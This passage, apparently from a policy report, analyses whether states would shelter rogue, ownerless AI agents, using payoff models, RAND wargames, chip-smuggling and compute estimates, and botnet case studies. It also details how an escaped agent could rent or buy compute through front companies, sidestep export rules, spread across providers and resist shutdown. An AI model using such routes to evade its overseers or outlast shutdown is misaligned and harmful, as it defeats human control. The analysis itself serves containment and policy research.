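The remaining option is to give the agent legal status and charge it fees. *The Fugitive Model*, a 2026 blog essay by Global Drafts, predicts that countries competing for investment may offer autonomous agents the right to own property, sign contracts and keep operating. Global Drafts argues that governments gave companies legal personality because it was useful for organising business, and that they might do the same for AI, but acknowledges that no state has done so. The closest official step the essay cites is from the UK's Law Commission, which in 2025 raised legal personality for AI as a "potentially radical option" for cases where nobody is liable for harm caused by an AI system.

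The government would collect fees, taxes and rent for its data centres. It would also know more about the agent, because a registered agent would have an address, accounts and a licence that officials could revoke. But foreign banks might refuse to deal with any registered agent, even a harmless one. If the government later wanted to switch the agent off, its own courts might obstruct the shutdown, since the agent would have property and contracts to defend.

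Global Drafts goes further, claiming that shutting down a registered agent's server in another country would become a diplomatic incident. That overstates what registration can do, because a company registered in Panama still has to obey French law on its French servers, and French police can seize them.

Dean Ball's proposed persistent identifiers would also give ownerless agents a legal identity, but as a way to control them. In Hyperdimensional, he adds that he would let lawful agents trade but limit their ability to buy houses or operate bulldozers. One version of his plan would attach the identity to the model, so crimes by some copies could get every ownerless copy blacklisted. A haven could undermine this by selling registrations to blacklisted agents. If other countries refused to recognise those registrations, though, they would give the agents little more than permission to stay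 in the haven.

### The obedient-copy argument

The strongest reason not to host an ownerless agent is that a state can usually run a similar one itself. The argument has five premises:

1. The state can get the agent's weights, or already has a model that is about as good.
2. It has the chips and engineers to run that model.
3. A copy under its officers' command will follow orders more reliably than the ownerless agent.
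4. The copy can do almost everything for the state that the ownerless agent could do.
5. Sheltering the ownerless agent brings extra risks, such as an attack on the host or foreign penalties for crimes the host did not order.

If all five are true, the state should seize the agent or switch it off, and run its own.

States already use AI agents in cyber operations without needing ownerless ones. According to the online law journal Just Security, Anthropic concluded in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked its coding tool, Claude Code, into attacking about 30 targets around the world. The group automated 80% to 90% of the operation. American cyber policy has also moved towards using AI agents to disrupt opponents as well as for defence.

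A rogue AI might not obey a state that ran a copy of it. The copy would have whatever tendencies led the original to escape its developer's control, and moving it to government servers would not remove them. Engineers could retrain it, run it on a sealed network and give it short tasks that officers check, but these precautions would make it slower and less useful. A state could avoid part of the problem by using a model that had not gone rogue. States with their own AI industries already have capable models and the means to run them, and other states can download the weights that developers publish.

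An agent that has been operating for months also has money, criminal customers and hidden access to foreign networks that a fresh copy lacks. Engineers could find some of this in its files, but the rest may depend on copies abroad. Still, the argument only requires the fresh copy to be easier to control and nearly as useful, and for a capable state it probably would be.

### When an ownerless agent might still be worth having

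If the agent runs on a better model than any the state has, the state has a reason to seize the weights. The better model gives it a reason to host the agent only if it cannot get the weights or cannot run them. The agent might keep the weights out of reach by renting a few machines in the country, running its main model elsewhere, and offering the host only its services. A poor state might also lack the engineers to run a copy, although it could hire some.

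Such an offer would appeal most to a government that feared losing access to foreign AI. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, by Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, is a memo based partly on a June 2026 workshop with the Carnegie Endowment. It describes governments that want guaranteed access to the best models and doubt American promises to provide it. After the United States blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, foreign reaction focused mainly on Washington's power to use a "kill switch". A model that no company can withdraw would suit such a government, but published weights have the same advantage without an ownerless agent attached.

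**Deniability** is a better reason for a state to use an ownerless agent, just as it is for using outside hackers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) points out that human involvement makes an autonomous cyber operation easier to trace, which gives governments a reason to let their agents act more independently. But a government can get much of the same protection by running its own obedient agent and lying about it, since that can also leave a rival unsure who was responsible.

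Uncertainty about who controls an agent can also hurt the host. In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, Panda (2026), a nuclear-weapons analyst, argues that an ownerless AI agent could provoke a war between two nuclear-armed states. Strategists call a war catalytic when a third party provokes it. Deep in a crisis, a frightened government that detected the agent might believe its adversary controlled it. An adversary that was only hosting the agent could then face retaliation for attacks it had not ordered and could not stop. Panda presents this as a theoretical possibility, but the risk comes from the same ambiguity that makes deniability attractive.

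A government close to defeat would worry less about the future. If its leaders think they have a 10% chance of staying in power, a loss of $1 billion next year counts as only $100 million to them. Political scientists call the risk-taking that results "gambling for resurrection". IAPS expects that governments that feel threatened with regime change may accept more danger in cyber operations that could disturb nuclear systems. Still, a government at war would normally prefer a weapon it can aim. It would have most reason to release an ownerless agent if it was about to lose its data centres and wanted its attacks to continue afterwards.

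The argument that a state would rather run an obedient copy than host a rogue AI assumes that the state as a whole makes the decision, so it doesn't account for officials who profit privately. An official who takes $1 million a year from a rogue agent keeps the money but shares the risk with the rest of the country, and would earn nothing from a copy run by the army.

IAPS thinks that rogue agents would find it easiest to operate in weak states with widespread corruption, where they could deal separately with officials, militias and criminal groups. In its scenario for such a state, agents pay for land and legal protection, then weaken the local authorities further and become "digital warlords". IAPS considers partnerships with stronger hostile states less likely, but thinks they could go further, with the agents supplying intelligence and technology. Both scenarios are fictional. IAPS partly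 modelled the first on Myanmar's scam compounds, so it is not separate evidence that an agent could operate as those compounds do.

### States that launch an agent and lose it

A state could also end up with a rogue agent without choosing to host one. IAPS expects governments to be the most likely early users of highly autonomous cyber agents, which take money and skill to build. Government contractors may also be among the first users, and they often face weaker oversight. An operator could lose control of an agent if it departed from its orders, if an adversary hijacked it, or if several agents interacted in unplanned ways.

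An agent that escaped its operator's control might not last. IAPS thinks early ones might fail to pay for their own compute and stop running before they did much damage. Their goals might also drift, and the operator could try to reprogram them or shut them down. Some older malware had a kill switch, and outsiders used one to stop WannaCry, ransomware that spread around the world in 2017.

However, the operator might not want to use the switch. If the agent was still hurting the state's enemies, officials could be tempted to wait, and the state would become a host by default. Asking other countries for help would also mean admitting who built the agent.

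The IAPS report includes a fictional story, set in 2029, in which secrecy is the main problem. American intelligence agencies lose a prototype during a test and spend weeks removing it from their networks. Months later, someone begins attacking cloud companies with methods that the agencies recognise. Western researchers blame the Chinese military until Chinese researchers report attacks on their own companies. The agencies know that the Chinese military is not responsible but cannot tell the public.

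To prevent such losses, IAPS recommends that governments fund research into monitoring and shutdown mechanisms for these agents. It also wants senior officials to use written risk assessments when deciding whether to authorise high-risk operations. It says states should affirm that existing norms against attacking civilians, critical infrastructure and nuclear command systems apply to AI agents too. IAPS acknowledges that many technical safeguards are immature, so a government that followed this advice could still lose an agent.

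### Do rival states share an interest in containment?

If an escaped agent can attack anyone, every government has some reason to want it stopped. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state that loses control of its AI in a race for superiority endangers all the others. They also think countries share an interest in keeping advanced chips away from terrorists and small pariah states, as they did with uranium. But small pariah states are among the likelier hosts for an ownerless agent, so it is mainly larger powers that share this interest.

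Similar warnings have come from Beijing and London. In November 2026 an essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced AI models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The same month the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The essay does not bind the Chinese government, and the compact is still a proposal.

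Rivalry could easily outweigh this common interest. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves expect states to threaten one another's AI projects with sabotage, from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think it could be stable. But a government that expects sabotage has good reason to suspect that a foreign request to inspect or shut down a data centre is a pretext for damaging its AI programme.

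A rogue agent may also harm some countries much more than others. If it mostly robs Americans, a government hostile to the United States could favour containing rogue AI in general and still leave this one alone. China's pursuit of scam bosses followed a similar logic.

Many governments may not be thinking about the problem. The memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance reports that rogue agents have not been central to debates about national control of AI in many middle powers and emerging economies. These countries worry more about depending on foreign technology, and many people there regard rogue agents as a remote danger. This is second-hand evidence of what governments think, because the memo is based on a workshop of experts from civil society, industry and academia. The memo adds that attitudes could change if widely available models began to cause serious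 harm across borders.

Cooperation between states could provoke a rogue agent. In one of Panda's scenarios, two nuclear-armed states try to regulate computing that an agent relies on, and the agent turns them against each other, perhaps by attacking one and framing the other.

### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercises

RAND, an American research organisation, has tested how officials might treat a rival during an attack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months beginning in spring 2025. In each run, between 11 and 14 people played senior members of the US National Security Council and advised the president. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. Everyone in the fourth run had government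 experience, compared with one of the 12 people in the third.

The scenario had two turns:

- **The attack.** Hackers or AI agents take over vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people die in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. The players do not know who is responsible.
- **One week later.** Intelligence agencies confirm that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking control of factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

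In the first turn, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would also discourage China from moving in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted China in a broad coalition. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. They did not think the United States could mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time.

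The players therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting military communications, isolating data centres the attackers might have entered, and preparing to disable dangerous robots. In all four runs, they wanted a better way to trace AI-enabled attacks.

Once they knew the attackers were AI agents, players in every run said that cooperation with other countries, including China, was vital. They wanted a private channel to Beijing set up before any crisis. They also asked for ways to deter hostile states from exploiting the chaos. Every group wanted to counterattack but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics.

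Nobody in the exercise played China, and the agents had spread everywhere instead of settling in one country. The results are therefore evidence of how Americans might approach a host, but not of how the host would respond. A government with the agent on its territory would have reason to fear that, in the first week, Washington might still think the government had ordered the attack. It could try to clear itself by revealing what it knew, but it might just as easily keep quiet, because admitting that the agent was there could look like a confession.

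### When hosting pays

The inequality for Russia's tolerance of ransomware groups needs one more term here, because a host can also seize an AI agent and run a copy. Sheltering the agent has to be worth more than that. A host that cares only about its own gains shelters the agent when

**V − L − F > C**

where

- **V** is the value of the agent's money, intelligence and harm to rivals, minus any harm it does at home;
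- **L** and **F** are, as before, the expected costs of losing control and of foreign penalties;
- **C** is the value of a copy that the state commands, after subtracting the copy's own costs and risks.

Suppose *V* is 60, *L* is 30 and *C* is 40. These and the other figures here are invented and are in millions of dollars a year. If a rival state retaliates, the host loses 100. The sheltered agent costs the rival 80, and the host's own copy costs it 30. Retaliating costs the rival 15 and halves the harm from the sheltered agent, but does not stop the host from using the copy. The first number in each cell below is the host's result and the second is the rival's.

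| | Rival does nothing | Rival retaliates |
|---|---|---|
| **Host seizes the agent and runs a copy** | 40, −30 | −60, −45 |
| **Host shelters the agent** | 30, −80 | −70, −55 |

The host does better by seizing the agent, whatever the rival does. The rival would retaliate if the host sheltered the agent, but it has no reason to if the host seizes the agent, since retaliating would only add to the rival's own losses.

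Different circumstances can reverse the host's choice. The next table compares sheltering the agent with running a copy or, if the host cannot run one, with switching the agent off, which has a value of zero.

| Circumstance | Value of sheltering | Value of the alternative | When sheltering pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state cannot run a copy | 30, or −70 after retaliation | 0 | If the chance of retaliation is below 30% |
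| It cannot run a copy, and heavy sanctions mean that retaliation costs it only 10 more | 30, or 20 after retaliation | 0 | Always |
| Deniability is worth another 20 | 50, or −50 after retaliation | 40 | If the chance of retaliation is below 10% |
| Its leaders have a 10% chance of staying in power, so they count later losses at a tenth | 57, or 47 after retaliation | 40 | Always |
| A corrupt official decides, takes a bribe of 1 and expects a personal cost of 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | Always |

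Penalties on the whole country would hardly affect a corrupt official's decision, because they would fall mostly on other people. To deter the official from taking a $1 million bribe, foreign governments would have to make the expected personal loss larger than the bribe. If the official had a one-in-four chance of being caught, the punishment would have to cost the official more than $4 million.

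## How much computing power could a rogue AI find in non-cooperating states?

One copy of a large AI model can run on a single server, and both Russia and China have far more hardware than that. Training a better model takes at least a thousand times as many chips, and of the more likely havens, only China has enough.

### What one copy needs

An AI chip works quickly only on data in its own fast memory, so a server's chips must together hold all the model's weights. The weights consist of numbers called parameters, and their size is

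**gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8**

Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits, but engineers can usually compress it to 4 bits, or half a byte, with little loss of quality. A model with a trillion parameters then takes up 500 gigabytes. It fits on a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, which went on sale in 2022 and have 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 in total. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top published models at about 1,000 gigabytes. Without further compression, a model of that size needs two such servers or one newer server with more memory.

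An H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts. Cooling adds roughly a quarter, bringing the total to 12.5 kilowatts, about what ten American homes use on average. One megawatt can therefore run 80 servers, or fewer if the cooling is makeshift.

A server can run several agents at once because they share one set of weights. Each agent also needs memory for the text it is working on. With an economical design, 100,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one) take about 7 gigabytes. The memory left over after loading the weights limits the number of agents:

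| Eight chips of this type | Total memory | Left after 500 GB of weights | Agents at 7 GB each |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 640 GB | 140 GB | 20 |
| H200 | 1,128 GB | 628 GB | about 90 |
| B300 | about 2,300 GB | about 1,800 GB | about 250 |

Agents on the same server share its computing power, so each one slows down as their number grows. But an agent spends part of its time waiting for web pages to load or programs to finish, and the chips can serve other agents during that time. A B300 server draws more power than an H100 server, but far less per agent.

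Smaller models need much less. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters takes 50 gigabytes of memory and fits on one H100, and one with 30 billion fits on a good gaming card. An agent could use such a model for simple jobs, but it would probably lose some of the skill that let it escape.

### What training needs

A leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, according to Barnett, and only a few to run. The time that training takes is roughly

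**seconds = operations needed ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip)**

Suppose that training a leading model takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations and that an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ per second in practice. Both are round assumptions, since companies rarely publish the real figures. Training would then take about 145 days with 100,000 chips and about five years with 8,000, by which time the model would be badly out of date.

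Eight thousand chips are still enough to train a useful model. A run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly what a good published model took in 2025, would last 11 days. An agent could also briefly train an existing model on new examples, such as successful break-ins. This takes a few servers, so even in a country with little hardware, an agent could change its own behaviour or get better at one kind of work.

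### China

China, which helps foreign police only some of the time, has much more computing power than any other state that might refuse to act against a rogue agent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from a research group that tracks AI hardware, finds that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same computing power. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, which would then be about 2 million. One per cent of that total would equal 2,500 servers with eight H100s each, enough for 50,000 agents by the arithmetic above.

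An earlier count, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), lists systems with 110,000 H100-equivalents in China in March 2025, against 850,000 in the United States. The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of world capacity, so the paper suggests multiplying each country's figure by five to ten. For China this gives 550,000 to 1.1 million, which is compatible with 2 million at the end of a year of rapid growth. The Chinese figures are the least certain. *GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) anonymises Chinese systems and rounds their specifications, and staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese data as lower bounds.

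China's chip industry supplies only part of what the country needs. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

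These comparisons matter for a race to train the best model, but an agent needs much less computing power to run. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) describes a Huawei system that connects up to 384 chips. A small fraction of one such system could run an agent if someone had adapted the agent's software to Huawei's chips.

### The smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and smuggling them has become a large business. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, traces chips that probably reached China through university purchases and through middlemen in Southeast Asia. Trade statistics also suggest smuggling through Malaysia. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia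 recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Epoch AI combined two estimates to reach its total of 660,000 H100-equivalents. The first starts from indictments and news reports about chips that left legal supply chains, which add up to nearly 300,000. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling brings it to about 530,000. The second is based on the number of dealers in China and how much each sells, and comes to about 700,000. Epoch AI's 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

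How dealers sell these chips may matter more to a rogue AI than the total. Selling them is legal inside China, and reporters have found dozens of dealers there. One dealer described orders of 200 or 300 chips at a time, and many others had only dozens of chips. A front company that wanted eight would be an ordinary small customer. Smuggled chips may also leave no formal record, which Barnett thinks could hide them from foreign governments. Chinese police could still question the dealers, so a buyer would depend on the police not taking an interest.

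### Russia

The best figure for Russia comes from a single trade. In 2024 journalists reported that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 Dell servers to Russia within five months, 998 of them with H100 chips. TechSpot's *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia* (2026) values the shipment at around $300 million and notes that the exports were legal under Indian rules. At about $270,000 apiece, the servers probably held eight chips each, so the shipment would have included nearly 8,000 H100s. By the same arithmetic as before, these chips could run about 20,000 agents on roughly 12.5 megawatts.

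TechSpot's figure of $108 million comes from the Finnish broadcaster Yle. Yle examined customs records from February 2022 onwards and found more than 300 companies selling Nvidia products to Russian buyers. The Indian shipment alone was worth nearly three times as much, so Yle's count must leave out a lot, perhaps because customs records list a server under Dell's name rather than Nvidia's. The total may also include small modules, like those found in Russian drones and missiles, that could not run a large model.

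More hardware is for sale. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* describes Runli Tech, a dealer in the Chinese city of Foshan that advertises on a Russian-language Telegram channel. In October 2026 it offered 80 servers with B300 chips, which it said were in Malaysia and could go to Russia through Hong Kong. It also offered two H200 servers, each with enough memory for the largest published models. The advertisements don't prove that these servers were delivered, but trade data shows that the company has shipped servers and semiconductors to Russia in the past three years.

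Russia could therefore support many agents if it chose to. It could also train models comparable to the good published models of 2025, but it would need many more chips to catch up with the leading companies. WireScreen reports that Russia is not developing frontier models and uses its advanced chips mainly for its defence industry.

### Iran, North Korea, Belarus and Myanmar

There are no reliable public counts of AI chips in these four countries. The 18% of AI compute that went to neither the United States nor China is split between them, Europe, Japan, the Gulf states and everyone else, so their share must be small. But it could still be enough. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A country with 0.01% of that would have 2,200, enough to fill 275 servers and run 5,500 agents.

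The entries for these four countries in the table are inferences from their isolation, wealth and electricity supply.

| Country | Known or likely hardware | Running copies | Training a leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | About 2 million H100-equivalents | Yes, in very large numbers | Yes |
| Russia | Probably at least 8,000 H100s | Yes, thousands | No, though it could train weaker ones |
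| Iran | No reliable count | Probably dozens or more | No |
| Belarus | No reliable count, but could buy through Russia | Probably dozens or more | No |
| North Korea | Few advanced chips | Probably some | No |
| Myanmar | No reliable count | A few servers, if someone brought them in | No |

Electricity limits some of these countries more than chips do. Iranian authorities have raided unlicensed Bitcoin mines that they blamed for overloading the grid, and they might notice an unexplained data centre from its power use. Militia-held parts of Myanmar have depended on Thailand for power. A single server would be much harder to notice in either place.

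### Renting machines abroad

A company in a restricted country can rent chips over the internet instead of owning them. IAPS reports that Chinese developers already rent enough American chips in data centres outside China for frontier AI work. This was mostly legal until November 2026. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the US Commerce Department had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export.

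A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), wants to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main terms:

- Anyone shipping advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Those countries include China, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.
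- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed that takes account of how precisely it calculates. Data centres that work as one count together.
- Data centres that already provide this much must get a licence within 90 days or face export restrictions.
- Shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand now also requires a licence, with exceptions for some American companies.

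An H100 scores about 15,800 units, so the threshold is around 760 chips, or 95 eight-chip servers. By the arithmetic above, 95 servers could run 1,900 agents. The rule therefore targets companies that want to train large models, and one rogue agent on one rented server would fall far below the threshold.

An ownerless agent also has no headquarters. If it rented computing power through a front company in Moscow, the rule could apply, but a front company in a country without an arms embargo would avoid it. The new licences for Southeast Asia could limit an agent's options more, because they make chips harder to smuggle onward. On the day the rule took effect, Runli Tech told its Russian customers that it could no longer guarantee the legal re-export of chips it held in Malaysia or Hong Kong.

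If the agent rents computing power abroad, that hardware is also outside the haven's protection. Whether enough rented or hijacked machines around the world could make up for that is a separate question.

### Competing with the chips' owners

Most AI chips belong to large organizations that watch them closely. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In countries that face export controls, owners have even more reason to watch their chips because they are harder to replace. Owners can see how busy each chip is, and an unexplained load would delay their own work.

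A ransomware gang takes nothing scarce from its host country, because its software can run on cheap servers. But a rogue agent that moved without permission onto a Russian defence contractor's machines would use chips that the state wanted for weapons. The contractor would probably call the security services, who might otherwise ignore an agent that robbed only foreigners. In the inequality for Russia's tolerance of ransomware groups, the lost chip time would add to *D*, the harm at home.

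An agent that pays for computing power has a better chance, because it may be able to afford chips even at inflated prices. Smuggled chips can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so suppose a server costs $540,000, twice what the Indian company's servers cost. If it lasts three years and electricity costs 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, the server costs about $187,000 a year. Split among 20 agents, that is about $780 a month each, before rent and repairs. A tenth of a North Korean IT worker's $10,000 monthly target would cover one agent's share.

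Money would not always get a rogue AI access to chips. A government that needs them for its army may refuse any price, and an official could take the AI's payments for months and then keep the server. A company that cannot use all its chips, perhaps because it lacks skilled staff or has lost its customers, might be the most promising supplier because it would have less reason to ask questions.

### Clusters that nobody monitors

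In *The Closing Window*, Barnett, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. He considers a regime that would gather all large groups of chips into monitored data centres and forbid training above a set amount of compute. People could keep using existing models on smaller, unmonitored clusters, because those models would not be catastrophically dangerous.

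This arrangement breaks down if somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model anyway and its weights get out. The weights would be a file of about 1,000 gigabytes, which is easy to copy, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted. Even leading models can run on a few chips, so Barnett thinks such a model could very likely run on an unmonitored cluster. Governments would then have to find and watch small clusters everywhere, including in states that refuse to help. He thinks pressure or the threat of force might be enough to deal with a few such states, but not if they held a lot of untracked hardware.

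The figures for Russia support the part of this argument about running a model. A thousand servers that arrived through one Indian company could run thousands of copies of today's largest published models. But a model that can run somewhere cannot necessarily do catastrophic harm from there. Twenty agents on one server might rob banks, but METR's threat model depends on a population large enough to do serious harm. Barnett allows for a version of this objection. Some models become more capable when they use more compute on each problem. If reaching dangerous levels of capability takes a great deal of compute, it may be possible only on large clusters, which are the easiest to monitor.

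Progress in software weakens that protection. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a training run that would take Russia's 8,000 chips five years would take 20 months with methods from one year later, and less than seven months with methods from two years later. At the fastest rate, it would take one month with methods from one year later. Russia could then build what had been a leading model, though by that time other countries would probably have better ones.

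Running an agent should become cheaper too. If a 50-gigabyte model could one day do what a 500-gigabyte model does now, an H100 server would have 590 gigabytes of memory left after loading the model instead of 140, enough for 84 agents instead of 20. Each step an agent takes would also require less computing. An agent could then pay for a year of work with less stolen money, and a smuggler could bring in the hardware it needs in a suitcase.

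Agents that steal would gain most from cheaper computing. Ball expects fees for piecework to fall along with the cost of computing, but cheaper computing would not reduce the value of stolen cryptocurrency.

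## Does a rogue AI need a haven if it can spread across many countries?

Copies of an AI agent can run in dozens of countries at once, while a ransomware boss can live in only one. Even if all those countries cooperate, their police might never remove every copy, because they would have to act everywhere at about the same time. If so, slow coordination would protect a rogue agent better than a friendly government could. Alternatively, scattered copies might lose machines too quickly to build up resources, which would make a protected base very valuable. Two networks of infected computers, Conficker and Mozi, provide some evidence, though neither involved an AI agent.

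### The case for spreading out

Dean Ball expects rogue agents to work in swarms. He writes in Hyperdimensional that a swarm could combine models from several developers and split itself among dozens of cloud companies, which would make it extremely difficult to dismantle.

Suppose a swarm rents machines from 30 companies, and each company has a 95% chance of finding and deleting all its copies within a week. If the companies succeed or fail independently, the chance that all 30 succeed is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. Otherwise, at least one copy survives and can start renting again, even if none of the companies is corrupt or hostile. In practice, the companies could warn each other and try again the following week, so the surviving copies would have to spread faster than the companies could find them.

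Nobody is in charge of the whole search, either. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes "open environments" in which agents use public infrastructure and no central authority governs them. Each organisation can control its own systems, but the remaining controls depend on collective action.

Decentralised hosting would make the search harder still. Hu and Rong describe how it works:

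1. People around the world offer their computers to a network, which pays them in digital tokens.
2. Programs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that thousands of computers maintain, assign the work and make the payments.
3. The agent runs inside a sealed part of the hardware, together with its weights and the secret keys to its money. The computer's owner cannot see inside and may not know what the machine is doing.

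Hu and Rong use "infrastructural hardness" for how well the system an agent runs on resists interference by any single party. An agent on an ordinary cloud service has little of it, however capable the agent is. Agents on a platform called Spore.fun have a lot of it because even the people who deployed them cannot shut them down alone, so punishing those people would not stop the agents. These agents also issue their own tokens to raise money and can launch further agents.

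An earlier agent, Truth Terminal, was easier to stop because it reached its audience through an account on X, which X could have suspended. It persuaded the investor Marc Andreessen to give it $50,000 in Bitcoin, and its supporters launched a cryptocurrency that was briefly valued at $1 billion.

Sealed hardware stops owners from reading or changing what runs on their computers, but owners can still unplug the machines. Hu and Rong acknowledge that a failure at any level, from the cables upwards, can affect the agent. Far fewer people could host a large model than a simple trading program, because a large model needs a server full of expensive chips. An agent with decentralised hosting therefore depends on many strangers instead of one protector, and it survives as long as enough of them stay online.

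### What happened with Conficker

The Conficker worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to another, reached nearly every country without any government's help. It appeared in November 2008 and exploited a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched a month earlier. About 30% of Windows computers were still unpatched in January 2009, according to an estimate in The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security.

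Every day, computers infected with the Conficker worm generated a list of 250 web addresses and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author needed to register only one, so defenders had to block them all. Microsoft, antivirus companies, researchers and the organisations that manage internet addresses formed the Conficker Working Group to do this.

The author responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, many of them under national domains such as .cn. The group had less than three weeks to arrange for more than 100 countries to block the addresses. SecurityWeek reported that most national registries had no formal relationship with ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, and that local laws sometimes hindered the effort.

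The group mostly succeeded. It twice made small mistakes in March 2009, which let the author update part of the network. Criminals then used the updated computers to sell fake antivirus software to almost a million people. But the author never regained control of most of the infected machines.

Cleaning those machines went much worse, and the group considered this its biggest failure. A year after the worm appeared, between 5 and 13 million computers were still infected. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) measured the clean-up in 62 countries. Infections peaked around the end of 2010 and then fell by 37% a year in the median country. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years.

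Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centres to help people clean their computers. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these centres made the clean-up faster. Internet providers may have ignored Conficker because the working group had already made it fairly harmless, so they might respond faster to an AI agent that was stealing from banks.

Blocking web addresses would do little against an AI agent, because each copy can decide for itself what to do next. But the Conficker worm stayed hidden partly by using very little computing power, and a large AI model would need much more.

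The worm's author may still have relied on a haven. The first version did not infect computers with Ukrainian keyboards, and some analysts thought this meant the author had ties to Ukraine and wanted to avoid breaking local law. If they were right, the author needed protection at home, even though the worm could run on infected machines abroad without a haven.

### A network that nobody runs

Conficker's infections declined once it ran out of new computers to infect, but those of Mozi, a network of hijacked routers and video recorders, have held steady. Mozi's devices pass the malware and lists of addresses directly to one another, so there is no central server to seize. In late 2023 someone, possibly the Chinese authorities or Mozi's own creators, sent out an update meant to shut it down.

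In *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen still found about 12,500 infected devices a day in 2025. Half the infections lasted less than about 10 hours, and the average was two days. The network kept its size because it infected devices as quickly as it lost them, even though nobody had updated the malware to exploit newer flaws.

A few devices lasted much longer. Mohammed and colleagues identified 83 that stayed active throughout the months they spent mapping the network. These were only 0.02% of the devices, but 71% of the others had listed them as contacts at some point, so removing them could seriously disrupt the network. They are the nearest thing Mozi has to a base, but no government is known to protect them, and they survive through neglect. An AI agent might likewise find a few forgotten servers where its copies could last for years.

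### The case that scattered copies stay weak

Some AI safety researchers doubt that scattered agents would ever pose much of a threat. Without a protected base, copies would have to keep moving, hiding and replacing lost machines, which would leave less time and money for anything else. To remain a threat, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies do, but with far less computing power. Those companies and their customers could use better models to find and fix the weaknesses that the agents exploit.

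A rogue AI would become easier to detect as it grew. A few copies might go unnoticed, but a large number of copies spending millions of dollars on compute would look like a large criminal organisation, which the police have many ways to investigate. Stealing compute wouldn't prevent detection for long, because the owners of AI chips watch their chips closely.

However, an agent can do harm without matching the best models if it can get past its victims' defences, and many organisations are slow to fix known flaws, as Conficker showed. It could also switch to better models as developers publish them, without training any, though a new model might not share the old one's goals. And it could split its copies into small groups with separate accounts and passwords, so that finding one group would not expose the rest.

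The sceptics' argument about falling behind also applies to most havens, because among the more likely ones, only China has enough chips to train a leading model. A base in Russia, for example, would help an agent keep running but wouldn't make it a serious competitor. The argument that scattered copies keep losing machines is a better reason to think a haven matters.

### A haven as a reservoir

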